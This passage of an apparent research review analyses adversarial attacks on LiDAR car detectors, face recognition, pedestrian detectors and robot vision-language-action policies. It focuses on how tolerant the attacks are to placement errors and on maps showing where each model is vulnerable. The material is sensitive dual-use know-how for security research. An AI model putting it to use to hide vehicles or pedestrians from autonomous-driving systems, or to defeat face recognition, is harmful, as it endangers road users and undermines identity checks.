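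They also varied the size of the clusters from 10 cm to 50 cm. Larger clusters worked better, with 94% success at 50 cm. The number of points increased with the square of the size, from one to 25, so the trial does not separate the effect of a wider object from that of more points. For a real object, the number of points also depends on distance. The beams of the Velodyne HDL-64E, which recorded the KITTI scans, are about 0.4 degrees apart vertically, or 14 cm at a distance of 20 m. A 20 cm object at that distance would return only one or two rows of points.

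### Tolerance depends on the attacker's goal

The trajectory attack also adds random clusters to PIXOR's input, but its goal is more precise than hiding a parked car. It moves or turns the box that the detector draws around the car, so that the driving software predicts that the car will pull out into the road. The main measure is the collision rate, the share of predicted paths that cross the path of the approaching vehicle.

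*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* reports that, in 100 recorded scenes, the collision rate fell gradually as random shifts increased from zero to 20 cm. The attack was fairly tolerant of shifts only up to 10 cm, the width of a cell. Clusters with a radius of 20 to 40 cm worked best. Larger ones were less effective and less consistent, probably because they filled many cells and pushed the box somewhere else.

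The two studies used different recordings, but the contrast in their results makes sense. Any change that lowers the detector's confidence in the car far enough will hide it, so the attack still works after many displacements, and extra points usually help. Far fewer arrangements of points will push a box in one particular direction. Using arbitrary objects therefore doesn't by itself make an attack tolerant of misplacement.

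### How fair the comparison with the mesh is

The distortion results only confirm that AdvLo does not depend on shape, which was already part of its design. Its clusters have random shapes, so distorting one produces another of the same kind, and the success rate could hardly have changed. Distorting the mesh, by contrast, destroys the shape that the optimiser computed. Zhu and colleagues do not specify how they distorted the mesh. Moving each vertex independently by 10 cm would leave a jagged surface, whereas a smooth bend of the same size might change the scan much less.

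The shift results are more informative, but they also favour AdvLo in some ways. Even with no added shift, the attack behind the 82% rate is already somewhat disturbed, because the points in each cluster scatter randomly around the chosen location. The published method also lets the search represent each object by a single point, while the trials used four. A location that works with one point may have a stronger effect than it needs when it gets four.

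Zhu and colleagues shifted AdvLo's clusters in random directions, so when there were several, one could still land well if another did not. The mesh, by contrast, is a single object and moves as a whole. An attacker who misjudged the car's position would shift every cluster the same way, and the researchers did not test that error.

Zhu and colleagues' copy of Tu and colleagues' mesh hid 77% of cars before any shift, about the same as the original, which suggests that the optimisation worked. However, the copy may have been smaller. Zhu and colleagues describe an object of 0.7 m by 0.7 m by 0.5 m. Tu and colleagues' formula allows each vertex to lie up to 0.7 m from the centre along each horizontal axis, and *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the same figure as the mesh's radius. The original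 could therefore have been up to 1.4 m wide. If the copy was half that width, a 15 cm shift was twice as large relative to the object's width.

Another difference is that AdvLo computed new locations for each frame and then attacked that same frame, whereas Tu and colleagues designed their mesh to work on cars not used in its design. Zhu and colleagues also tried a universal version of AdvLo, with one set of positions for every car. It needed seven objects and hid 72.7% of cars, so AdvLo's ability to work with few objects depends largely on tailoring the attack to a known scene. They did not report how shifting the objects affects the universal version.

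The biggest difficulty is that the mesh was optimised only for its intended position and shape, with nothing to make it tolerate errors in either. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an attack that optimises an object's shape over a sample of positions and orientations. Its success rate stayed high at positions and orientations outside the sample, and was sometimes higher there. But that object hides only itself, so it does not need to stay aligned with a car, and the result may not apply to a mesh on a roof that has to hide the car beneath it.

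A fairer test would optimise the rooftop mesh over random shifts and distortions and repeat the trials. If its success rate still collapsed at 15 cm, that would be good evidence that shape attacks are less tolerant than location attacks. The current comparison shows only that AdvLo's locations tolerated large shifts on PIXOR, while a mesh optimised without allowance for error did not.

Both sets of results also depend on how the added points imitate a real object. The mesh simulation traces the sensor's beams, while AdvLo adds random points to the scan. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) criticizes AdvLo's method for ignoring occlusion, since a real object would block beams from reaching whatever is behind it. For an object above a roof, most of the blocked points would belong to the background and not to the car, so ignoring occlusion may have little effect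 on these trials.

A more serious problem is that some positions may be out of the sensor's view. The highest beam of the HDL-64E points only 2 degrees above the horizontal. On the KITTI recording car, the sensor stood about 1.7 m above the road, so at a distance of 10 m it could detect nothing higher than about 2.1 m. For an ordinary car, AdvLo's search space extends above that height, and the published algorithm does not restrict it to positions that a beam can reach. Zhu and colleagues' outdoor trials with drones avoid this problem because every point came from a real object.

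### Penalising sensitivity to position

In their other 2021 study, Zhu and colleagues attacked segmentation models. The attacker chooses how many objects to use, and the optimiser searches for positions that keep both the loss L and the gradient penalty η‖∇L‖ low. The penalty favours positions where small placement errors change the loss only slightly.

The loss L has three terms. The segmentation term adds a penalty for every target point that does not have the label the attacker wants. The semantic term decreases as the network's internal description of the scene gets closer to its description of a reference scene, such as a road with no car on it. The occlusion term adds a very large penalty if something blocks the sensor's view of an added object, a problem that AdvLo does not solve.

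The study tried to hide a vehicle by getting its points labelled as ground, and to make the road ahead look like vegetation. For each goal, Zhu and colleagues took 20 scenes of five frames from SemanticKITTI, a version of the KITTI recordings with a label on every point. They added five clusters to each scene and moved each cluster in a random direction, up to a set distance. The table shows the share of target points that received the label the attacker wanted.

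| Goal | No shift | 5 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a vehicle | 83% | 79% | 77% | 74% | 69% | 61% |
| Change the road surface | 78% | 73% | 68% | 66% | 58% | 50% |

Both attacks weakened steadily, with no sudden collapse. The road attack lost more, 28 points compared with 22.

AdvLo's success rate is the share of frames in which the car disappears, whereas the segmentation rate is a share of points. The contrast between these figures and AdvLo's flat curve therefore does not show that the penalty failed to help. If each vehicle has the same number of points, a rate of 61% could mean that 61% of vehicles vanish completely and the rest are untouched, or that every vehicle keeps 39% of its points, which might be enough for a detector to find them all. A share of points also falls with every small loss of effect, while AdvLo's rate changes only when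 a car's confidence crosses the threshold. The segmentation attack could thus show a steeper decline even if it were equally tolerant.

The penalty's own contribution is unknown because Zhu and colleagues did not test the attack without it. They removed the semantic term, which weakened the attack, and tried random positions, which had little effect. Measuring the penalty's contribution would require setting η to zero and repeating the shifts.

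Some of the tolerance could also come from the optimiser generating new random clusters at every step, with up to ten points spread over as much as 30 cm. A position can score well over many steps only if it works for many arrangements of points, some of which lie well away from the centre. This is a form of EOT applied to shape, and it probably provides some tolerance of small shifts as well.

There are also reasons to expect the penalty to be weak. The segmentation term stays at zero once every target point has the label the attacker wants, so its gradient is then zero even near an edge, although the semantic term can still provide a gradient there. The black-box version estimates the gradient by moving the inputs slightly and measuring the change in the loss. This compares the loss at separate positions, but the small step between them may not be close to a real placement error of 10 cm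 or 30 cm.

### Newer detectors

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of these shift and distortion trials on newer LiDAR detectors. Zhu and colleagues ran AdvLo on three other models, but without shifting the objects. It hid 89% of cars from F-PointNet with an average of about three locations, 74% from PointPillars with six and 71% from VoxelNet with 5.6. An attack that needs twice as many objects has more chances for a placement error, but no one has tested whether the adversarial regions in these models are as wide as in PIXOR.

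Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the rooftop attack and ran it on five detectors published between 2018 and 2021. They measured success as the fraction of average precision that the detector lost. On KITTI, with boxes compared from above, the original mesh reduced the detectors' average precision by between 2% and 16%. An improved loss function raised the reduction for PointPillars from 12% to about 24%. The 77% for PIXOR is a share of hidden cars, so these figures do not contradict it, but they suggest a much weaker attack.

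Against some of these detectors, the computed shape worked no better than a plain sphere. On KITTI, the sphere reduced PV-RCNN's precision by 6.5%, compared with 2.3% for the mesh. In CARLA, a driving simulator, it was also more effective than the mesh against PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN and SECOND. Where a sphere works as well as a computed shape, errors in making that shape should do little to weaken the attack. The results for PIXOR may therefore overstate how precisely a rooftop attack must be carried out against other models.

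Cheng and colleagues tested one kind of error, capture error, by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to simulated scans for PointPillars. In a scenario where another car cuts in, average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.33 with the original mesh on the roof and from 0.58 to 0.41 with the sphere. With nothing on the roof, it rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The noise therefore seems to have helped the attack, even for an object with no computed shape. A misplaced object could have quite different effects, because its points all move together.

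*OBJVanish* (2025) provides some indirect support for using several objects. In CARLA simulations, changing the properties of a single object did not produce an attack that worked across LiDAR detectors, but combinations of objects affected most of them. However, an attack that works on many detectors may not work in many positions.

Recent work on laser attacks tests a different kind of aim, the choice of which parts of a car to attack. You et al. simulated spoofing, in which an attacker interferes with the LiDAR's returning pulses to remove or displace points on a car. They divided the view of each car into wedges one degree wide and measured the recall of PointPillars, the share of cars it still found. Recall fell to zero with 30 wedges when the attack started with the most influential ones, and with 50 when it chose them at random. Poorly aimed attacks therefore needed more wedges but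 still succeeded. However, spoofing removes or displaces the car's own points, whereas an added object has to mislead the detector while those points remain in view.

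## Maps of where a detector is vulnerable

The shift trials tested only positions near those a search had already chosen. A map scores every position around an object, so it should show more directly whether a detector is vulnerable at isolated points or across whole regions. Some maps score each point the sensor returned from the object by how much it helps the detector find the object. Others score positions in space by how much adding points there lowers the detector's confidence. Only the second kind directly shows where an attacker could place something, but most of the methods developed from work on the object's own points.

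### Critical points in PointNet

*PointNet* (2016) describes a network that classifies a set of points S by calculating

f(S) = γ(max h(x)), with the maximum taken over all points x in S.

The function h turns each point into K numbers, called features. Max-pooling keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points, and γ turns those K maxima into class scores. Deleting a point that supplies none of the maxima leaves the output unchanged. PointNet calls the points that supply the maxima "critical points", a narrower term than "points with a large influence". There are at most K of them, because each feature needs only one point to supply its maximum.

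In the robustness tests, K and the number of points in each cloud were both 1,024, so the theorem's limit would allow every point to be critical. But deleting half the points at random lowered accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points.

A critical point in this sense is not necessarily a weak spot. Suppose the tip of an aeroplane's wing has a value of 0.90 for some feature and the point beside it has 0.88. Deleting the tip lowers the maximum by only 0.02, while deleting the whole wing could lower it much more. *Learning to Sample* (2018) tried to thin out point clouds by keeping the critical points that supply the most maxima, and found that this worked only when a large share of the points remained. The number of maxima a point supplies is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Still, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) disputes PointNet's robustness to deliberate changes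 and reports successful attacks based on critical points.

Added points likewise change the output only if they exceed an existing maximum. *PointNet* passes every point in a cube around the object through h and keeps those that exceed none of the maxima. The resulting "upper-bound shape" is an exact map, for one object, of where any number of points can be added without changing the output. A point added outside the shape can change the output, though not necessarily for the worse. Detectors that divide a street into a grid have no equivalent map, because they do not reduce the whole scene to one list of maxima.

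### Scores for the object's own points

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, gave every point a score instead of sorting points into critical and non-critical. A gradient cannot measure deletion directly, because a point is either present or absent. They therefore imagined sliding each point towards the centre of the cloud, where it would reveal little about the object's shape. The score is

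s = −r² ∂L/∂r,

where r is the point's distance from the centre and L is the classifier's loss. A high score means that pulling the point inwards makes the classification worse. To check the approximation, they compared deleting 100 points with moving the same points to the centre, and the network chose the same class in more than 95% of cases.

They then deleted 200 of the 1,024 points in each object from ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn shapes. PointNet's accuracy was 87.7% when they deleted points at random, 58.1% when they deleted the critical points that supplied the most maxima, and 44.3% when they deleted the points with the highest scores. The highest-scoring points always formed clusters, such as the base of a lamp, so deleting them removed a whole part of the object. People also misidentified some of the shapes that remained.

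Some of the clustering may come from the procedure. Zheng and colleagues deleted five points at a time and recalculated the scores after each round. Once a point is deleted, its neighbours can take over the maxima it held, which makes them more important in the next round. But this substitution is also a reason to expect regions to matter more than single points.

Street scans need a different method. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) point out in *OccAM's Laser* that a real scan has no points on the far side of an object and may have useful ones inside it, such as points on a driver seen through a side window. The centre of the cloud can therefore be informative. Their method repeatedly deletes random parts of the scan and runs the detector on the rest. A point's importance is the average similarity between the original box and the best matching box from each trial that kept that point.

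The method deletes whole voxels because deleting points independently would almost never remove one side of a car and leave the other intact. The voxel grid turns and shifts between trials, so the same points do not always disappear together. The method also deletes a larger share of each nearby object, because a car at 10 m fills about four times as many voxels as one at 50 m and is therefore harder to remove. Averaging the maps of many objects of one class revealed regions of particular importance. These maps show which existing points support a detection, but an attacker who adds an object needs to know where new points would do the most harm.

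### The adversarial region map

Zhu and colleagues mapped the effect of added points, using the same adversarial scores that AdvLo uses in its search. They divided an 8 m square centred on each car into 1,600 cells, each 20 cm wide, and gave each cell the average score of the random locations inside it. With the search's usual settings, a cell would average about 12 to 31 locations. They mapped 100 KITTI cars this way and averaged the maps into one for PIXOR and one for VoxelNet.

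In both average maps, most of the high scores lie along the car's edges, although the two patterns differ, and the middle of the roof scores lower. Zhu and colleagues suggest that points near the edges distort the outline the detector uses to recognise a car, whereas the LiDAR rarely records the top of the roof.

The high-scoring regions grow with the car's distance, in tests that grouped cars at 5 to 20 m, 20 to 35 m and 35 to 70 m. A distant car returns fewer points, so a few added points make up a larger share of what the detector receives. Some locations score highly in all three groups. The car's size and the angle from which the sensor views it make little difference, but the maps for three streets differ even though the cars were similar in size and distance. The surroundings evidently affect which positions work, so an attacker may have to repeat the search on each new street.

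Maps of single cars are better evidence about regions than the averages are. Zhu and colleagues show three, all from successful attacks on PIXOR. In all three, the locations that AdvLo chose lie in or near high-scoring cells, and the cells around those locations also score highly. Few of the high-scoring cells contain a chosen location, and in one map only one does. This would be expected if neighbouring cells are interchangeable, because AdvLo discards every location it does not need. In another test, one added point changed the network's internal features over an area around the car, so a point's effect can extend well beyond its own cell.

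To check the scores, Zhu and colleagues put four points at random positions in each of the highest-scoring cells, and PIXOR's confidence in the car fell. When they filled the lowest-scoring cells instead, it rose slightly. The scores therefore predict the direction of the effect, even for points scattered at random within a 20 cm cell. But they filled several cells at once, so the check does not isolate the effect of any one cell. They also do not specify whether they took the cells from each car's own map or from the average map. If they used each car's own map, the check shows only that the scores are repeatable on the scans that produced them.

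The map's resolution limits what it can show about placement error. A working region 5 cm across and one 20 cm across could both appear as a single high-scoring cell. The map is also a top-down view that merges locations at different heights, so it cannot show how far an object could drop before the attack failed.

### Integrated gradients

An ordinary gradient can be close to zero even for an important point, for instance when the detector is so confident that a small change makes no difference. Integrated gradients, a method from image research, gets round this by moving the input from a baseline to its real value in small steps and adding up the gradients on the way. For a coordinate x with baseline b, the contribution to the detector's output F is

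(x − b) ∫₀¹ F′(b + a(x − b)) da,

where F′ is the derivative with respect to that coordinate and a runs from the baseline (0) to the real value (1).

*Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients* (You, Hau and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the detector PointPillars, using 25 steps. The paper takes cars 5 to 8 m ahead of the sensor in 400 KITTI scenes, rescales each car to a grid of 64 by 32 cells, and adds up the contributions in each cell. The positive contributions lie mostly along the edges, with weaker or negative ones in the middle.

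They then simulated a laser attack that moves a car's points up to 2 m along their beams, and tested it on another 100 scenes. Aiming at the most influential points did not help a great deal, which suggests that no small group of points matters far more than the rest. The table shows the share of cars hidden when the attack could choose points from anywhere on the car.

| Points moved | Random choice | Most influential first |
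|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 82.4% |
| 150 | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| 200 | 94.4% | 91.7% |

With about a hundred cars, most of these differences could be due to chance. You et al. suggest that the patches they had designed from the map already contained the most critical points, so a finer choice could add little. That could explain similar results within those patches, but not the results in the table, where the attack could choose points anywhere on the car. Either the map did not identify the most influential points on an individual car, or no small group of points was influential enough to matter.

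The 2026 study by You and colleagues is much larger and tests attacks on one-degree wedges of a car instead of single points. It uses 7,481 scenes from KITTI and 34,149 from nuScenes, another collection of driving recordings. It covers two detectors and includes pedestrians as well as cars. A comparison of 30 influential wedges with 50 random ones showed that aiming mattered more than in the 2024 study. This may be because disturbing a wedge removes a whole slice of the car, leaving fewer neighbouring points to compensate.

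You et al. conclude that detectors concentrate their evidence in a small subset of regions, but their results suggest that it is less concentrated than that. For cars at 5 to 8 m, the whole target area covers about 50 wedges. Attacking the 10 most influential wedges hid 26.5% of cars, and attacking 20 hid 87.7%. Attacking wedges with negative scores, where the car's points supposedly count against a detection, also hid cars, and with more than 40 wedges it worked just as well.

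At about 25 m, five wedges were enough to hide 94.5% of cars. This is not evidence that vulnerability is concentrated in particular parts of the car, because a car 1.8 m wide seen from behind at that distance spans only about four degrees, and five wedges can cover all of it.

The maps were still useful when applied with some error. With a budget of 30 wedges, misjudging the car's position by 20 cm along any axis lowered the success rate by at most two points from 99.2%, and misjudging its heading by 20 degrees left it above 94%. Shifting the map itself two cells to the right reduced the rate to 72.3%, and You and colleagues do not explain why. Thirty wedges cover more than half of the target area, so even a badly aimed attack will hit many of the influential ones. The same errors might lower the success rate far more for an attack with ten wedges.

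### Where the maps agree and differ

All of these maps of cars give the edges more weight than the middle. The agreement is encouraging because Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of added points on PIXOR and VoxelNet, while the integrated-gradients maps show the contribution of existing points to PointPillars and SECOND. But the integrated-gradients maps may highlight the edges partly because more points lie there. The method adds up the contributions of all the points in a cell, so cells with many points tend to have larger totals, and a LiDAR records most of its points on a car's outer surfaces. Averaging the contribution per point would help to separate the importance of the points from their number.

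The exact vulnerable areas vary with the detector. In the 2026 maps, PointPillars depends most on the left corner of the car and SECOND on an L-shaped strip along its edges. These differences seem to matter little for an attack. Attacks based on the PointPillars map hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, compared with 88.1% for attacks based on SECOND's own map. A map made from KITTI was also slightly more effective on nuScenes than the map made from nuScenes.

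You and colleagues call Zhu and colleagues' map unrepresentative because it uses 100 samples from one dataset and only one class of object. The criticism is fair for the average map, especially once it is divided into three groups by distance, direction or street. It matters less for AdvLo, which searches each scene separately and so doesn't rely on a typical car. The newer maps are also narrower than the number of scenes suggests, because they cover only cars 5 to 8 m away, while Zhu and colleagues' map covers distances of up to 70 m. The success rates for PointPillars on KITTI are all multiples of 1/717, which implies about 700 cars.

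You and colleagues extend their criticism about blocked beams to Zhu and colleagues' earlier map, and they present their own map as more faithful to the physics. But they tried two baselines for the integrated gradients, one that moves points along the beams and one that moves them towards the nearest corner of the car, and the resulting maps worked about equally well. They conclude that making the map does not depend on the physics of the beams. Blocked beams could still matter more for Zhu and colleagues' map, because it scores added objects.

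### Stickers on faces

Camera studies can test positions more thoroughly, since pasting a sticker into a photograph takes almost no time. *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) used ordinary cartoon-like stickers and varied only their position and angle. Wei, Guo and Yu took 1,000 face photographs from each of two public collections and tried one sticker at every permitted position, leaving the eyes and mouth uncovered. For each position, they recorded whether the face-recognition model FaceNet identified the wrong person.

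The positions where the sticker worked formed clusters for 96.5% of the faces it could disguise in one collection and 97.8% in the other. About 60% of these faces had a single cluster, and most of the rest had several. Moving the sticker away from the best position gradually raised the probability of the correct identity and lowered that of the wrong one.

Some clustering is inevitable, because shifting a sticker by one pixel barely changes the picture. On a face 150 pixels wide, a pixel is about a millimetre, so a cluster several pixels across could still be too small to place a sticker in by hand. Wei and colleagues do not report the clusters' sizes, which would be the most useful figures for judging placement error.

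Their search algorithm provides indirect evidence that the clusters are large enough to be useful. It starts with 120 random combinations of position and angle and repeatedly generates new ones from the best so far. A standard version of this search disguised 29.0% of faces from FaceNet, using an average of 1,107 queries to the model. Adding a step that tries the neighbouring positions in eight directions around the best candidates raised the rate to 54.8% and reduced the queries to 871. Also changing the search's target when another identity was close to becoming the model's top match raised the rate to 76.3% and reduced the queries to 478. Trying every position at 30 angles disguised only slightly more faces, 79.5%, and took 11,640 queries.

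Wei and colleagues also pasted real stickers on nine people at the calculated positions. As the subjects turned their heads, FaceNet misidentified them in 93% to 98% of video frames, and two other models did so in 82% to 91%. Hand placement must have introduced some error, but they did not measure it or vary it deliberately. They did test an error in shape by having the search treat the sticker as flat rather than bent around a cheek or forehead, and FaceNet's misidentification rate fell to between 48% and 60%. A sticker position can therefore work despite ordinary hand placement and still depend on an accurate model of the sticker's shape.

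### What averaging hides

In the face study by Wei and colleagues, one sticker worked on most individual faces only in one or a few clusters of positions, which lay in different places on different people. When its successful positions were pooled across all faces, 17% were on the forehead, 29% between the eyebrows, 19% on the left cheek, 21% on the right cheek and 14% on the chin. These totals alone could give the impression that the sticker works almost anywhere on a face.

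Averaging maps over many scenes can also make isolated vulnerable points look like a smooth region. Suppose each of 100 cars has exactly one cell, at a random place along its edge, where an added object hides the car. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide has about 63 cells around its edge, so each cell would work for one or two cars, and the average map would show a fairly even band of vulnerability all the way round. An attacker who picked one cell from that band would hide only one or two of the 100 cars. The high-scoring edges in Zhu and colleagues' average maps could therefore come from wide regions in every scene, scattered points in every scene, or a mixture. Their three maps of single cars and the AdvLo shift trials suggest regions, at least for PIXOR, because both keep the scene fixed.

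A high score also doesn't mean that one object in that cell would be enough to hide a car. AdvLo scores locations in groups, so a location's score can depend partly on the others in its set, or the location may work only in combination with them. Averaging over many random sets reduces this effect, but the score still measures how a location performs alongside others, usually dozens of them. AdvLo often needed several locations to hide a car, so for many cars no single high-scoring cell could have been enough.

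A direct test would be to place one object in each cell in turn, leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and record whether the detector misses the car. At the 0.56 seconds per query that Zhu and colleagues report, testing all 1,600 cells would take about 15 minutes per car, or roughly a day for 100 cars. Testing every pair of cells would take about eight days per car, which helps explain why they sampled random sets. For cars that one object can hide, the single-object test would show the size and shape of each region where the attack works, at a resolution of 20 cm. Smaller cells would show how quickly the attack fails near the region's edge.

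## Shifting, rotating and miscutting patches in digital images

The camera equivalent of the LiDAR shift trials is to paste an adversarial patch slightly wrongly into a photograph. Researchers compute the patch for its intended place and freeze it. They then move it by a few pixels, turn it by a few degrees or trim its edge in software, and run the model again. If A is a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the image x and 0 elsewhere, the model receives

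(1 − A) ⊙ x + A ⊙ q,

where q holds the patch's colours and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A shift moves A and q together, while a cutting error changes only A.

Like the LiDAR trials, these digital edits isolate the effect of the misplacement or the cut. They leave out the printer's colour errors, creases in cloth and camera blur. Rotation is a less clean test than shifting because the software has to blend neighbouring pixels to turn the patch, which slightly blurs the pattern. Shifting by whole pixels copies every colour exactly.

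### Searching for a tolerant position

Luo and Xu (2019), in *Region-Wise Attack*, made misplacement part of the attack's design. Their attack covers a region of the image with one flat colour. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, it starts by covering the whole image and repeatedly halves the covered area, keeping the half that most lowers the classifier's probability for the right label. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, it starts with small regions and expands them. In the main digital tests, the regions could cover at most 1.6% of the image, or about 8 by 8 pixels on a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a traffic sign.

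A fine-tuning step then tries moving the region by several distances m in eight directions d: up, down, left, right and the four diagonals. It chooses the m and d that maximise

(number of images in X on which the moved region succeeds) / |X|,

where X is a set of pictures of the same object under different conditions.

Luo and Xu describe this as finding the position where the attack tolerates the most misplacements, but the formula as printed counts the images on which the attack works at each position. Suppose the attack on a single image works at positions 1 to 9 along a line. The formula gives positions 2 and 5 the same score, because the attack works at both. Counting the misplacements of one, two and three pixels each way that the attack tolerates would give position 5 a score of six and position 2 a score of four. With many images, the formula may still give the middle a higher score,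 because the attack is more likely to fail near an edge when the sign sits slightly differently in the frame.

The results do not establish how well the step works against misplacement, because Luo and Xu report no trial that moves the finished region by a known distance. They tested three road signs under blur and changes of contrast, with 1,000 samples for each kind of change. Fine-tuning raised the attack's rate of producing the chosen wrong label from 63–65% to 87–90%. For attacks that accepted any wrong label, the rate rose from about 83% to 95%. Most of the gain may come from a second step in the fine-tuned version, which chose regions by their average effect over many photographs.

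### A white patch with a computed outline

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports such a trial. Its patch hides a pedestrian from a visible-light camera and an infrared camera at once. The patch is made of aerogel, an insulator that looks white to the first camera and blocks body heat from the second. It has no pattern, so the attack depends only on its outline. A search moves points around the edge of a circle, joins them with a smooth curve, and keeps the shapes that most reduce the detectors' confidence.

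The trial tested two patches per person against the detector YOLOv3, using 120 pairs of images in which the detector had found the pedestrian. An attack succeeded only if YOLOv3 missed the person in both images. With the patches in place, the success rate was 73.33% (88 of 120 pairs). It fell to 64.17% after a shift of 3 pixels and to 55.00% after a shift of 5. It was 68.83% with 5% of the shape missing and 60.83% with 10% missing. The 68.83% is probably a misprint for 68.33%, which would match both the reported drop of 5.00 points and a whole number of image pairs.

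Wei, Huang and colleagues' longer version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), compares the computed outline with plain shapes of the same size in the same places. Circles succeeded in 15% of cases, and squares, rectangles and triangles in at most 6%. The computed outline worked far better than any of these shapes, even when it was 5 pixels out of place.

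The search starts from circles with a radius of 15 pixels. Trimming 10% of such a circle's area evenly around its edge would shorten the radius by only about 0.8 pixels, yet the loss in the trial was larger than for a 3-pixel shift. If the trimming was even, the attack is more sensitive to the patch's size than to its position. However, the description of the trial does not specify where the material was missing, and a single missing piece would not support that conclusion. The trial did not include patches cut too large.

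Searching over the patches' positions as well as their shapes raised the success rate to 83.33%. The error trial used the version with fixed positions, so it is unknown whether the better positions were also more tolerant of errors.

### Patterned patches on faces

Face-recognition patches usually have a computed pattern, and its effect depends on where the patch sits on the face. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, found that a pattern computed for a place near the eye tended to look like an eye, and one computed for the eyebrow like an eyebrow. When they kept a pattern fixed and tried it at every permitted position, it worked only close to its original position. In the *Adversarial Sticker* tests, by contrast, some faces had several clusters of positions that worked.

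Their attack therefore searches for the pattern and position together. To make the result less sensitive to placement, at each step they also shrank the pattern to half size and enlarged it again, which removes the finest detail. The table shows how often two face-recognition models failed to identify the right person, with a patch 30 pixels wide and 25 high.

| Error | FaceNet | ArcFace50 |
|---|---|---|
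| None | 96.65% | 72.09% |
| 2-pixel shift | 96.65% | 71.36% |
| 3-pixel shift | 90.59% | 56.91% |
| 5-pixel shift | 79.24% | 53.11% |
| 5-degree rotation | 93.12% | 63.85% |
| 15-degree rotation | 83.21% | 53.20% |

A 2-pixel shift barely reduced the attacks' success, as the smoothing should ensure. But Wei and colleagues do not report the same shifts without smoothing, so how much it helped is uncertain. The success rate against ArcFace50 fell by more than 14 points with the third pixel, but by only four more with the next two. Some attacks evidently tolerated much larger shifts than others.

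Rotation did more damage than the distance it moves the pixels would suggest. Turning this patch by 5 degrees moves an average point by about 1 pixel and the corners by 1.7, yet it lowered the ArcFace50 result by eight points, compared with less than one for a 2-pixel shift. A convolutional network that tolerates small shifts may not tolerate rotation, because its templates keep a fixed angle. The blurring that comes with rotation may also have contributed.

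### From pixels to centimetres

A shift in pixels can be converted to a physical placement error using the object's height. If an object of real height H spans h pixels, a shift of n pixels corresponds to a distance of nH/h. For a person 1.75 m tall who spans 200 pixels, one pixel is 0.875 cm, so the shifts of 3 and 5 pixels would be 2.6 cm and 4.4 cm, and loose clothing can easily slip that far.

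The physical distance covered by 5 pixels depends on the scale of the image. If a pedestrian spans about 200 pixels, 5 pixels cover 4.4 cm. At twice the distance, the pedestrian spans about 100 pixels and 5 pixels cover 8.8 cm. At half the distance, they cover 2.2 cm. Shrinking the photograph before it reaches the detector has the same effect as moving the camera farther away. In a close-up of a face, at about 1 mm per pixel, 5 pixels cover 5 mm. On a traffic sign 60 cm wide that fills a 64-pixel image, a single pixel covers 9 mm.

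A success rate "after a 5-pixel shift" means little without the size of the object in the image. Giving the shift as a fraction of the patch's width is more useful, because that fraction stays the same as the camera moves away. A 26 cm wide patch placed 4.4 cm out of position is off by about a sixth of its width, whether the person spans 200 pixels or 100. The more distant view may still be harder for the attack, but only because the camera records the patch in fewer pixels.

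### Outline, texture or position

By the fairest available measure, the outline attack, which uses a plain white patch, was not clearly more tolerant of shifts than the patterned face patch. It might be expected to be, because sliding a plain white patch changes the image only near the patch's edges, while sliding a patterned one can change almost every pixel it covers. A 5-pixel shift is a sixth of the width of both the face patch and the circles from which the outline search starts. After that shift, the outline attack kept 75% of its original success rate, while the face patch kept 82% on FaceNet and 74% on ArcFace50. The face patch's results thus varied as much between the two face models as they differed from the outline attack's.

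The comparison is also uneven, because the outline attack had to fool two cameras. If the shift affected the two images independently and equally, the attack on each image alone would have kept about 87% of its successes, more than for either face model. Requiring the attack to fool both cameras could therefore hide a real advantage of the outline.

How well an attack survives shifting may depend more on the margin by which it succeeds than on what carries it. Both searches stop as soon as the attack works, so they tend to leave little margin. FaceNet was much easier to fool than ArcFace50, which suggests that attacks on FaceNet had more margin. Confidence scores after the shifts would test this explanation, but neither study reports them.

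Results on faces also do not apply directly to detectors. In the face trial, the model compared each picture with 5,752 people, and the attack succeeded if any wrong person was the closest match. A hiding attack has to suppress the detection altogether while most of the body remains in view. Luo and Xu attacked classifiers, so among these three studies only the trial on YOLOv3 measures how a misplaced patch affects a detector.

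### Robots and newer detectors

In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked world action models, which control a robot and learn to predict how the scene around it will change. They pasted a patch 81 pixels wide into the top-left corner of one camera's view. In simulation, the robot then failed all 50 attempts at each of 40 household tasks. When they moved the same patch to any of the other three corners, the robot succeeded in 93.5% to 95% of attempts, about as often as with a random patch. New patches computed for those corners again reduced its success to zero.

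This result does not establish extreme sensitivity to position, because the smallest move was 143 pixels, nearly twice the patch's width. Part of the image encoder also works on a grid of 16-pixel-wide cells, and 143 is one pixel short of nine cells, so the move changed both the patch's location and its alignment with the grid. Either change could have caused the failure. Moving the patch by 128 pixels, exactly eight cells, would keep the alignment and separate the two explanations. Moving it by a single pixel would show how much alignment matters on its own.

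In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed a 25 cm patch on a simulated table, under the object the robot had to handle. They tested five control models, including vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. With one version of the patch under the object, the robot completed 24% to 49% of tasks, depending on the model. With the same patch at three fixed places elsewhere on the table, it completed 50% to 91%.

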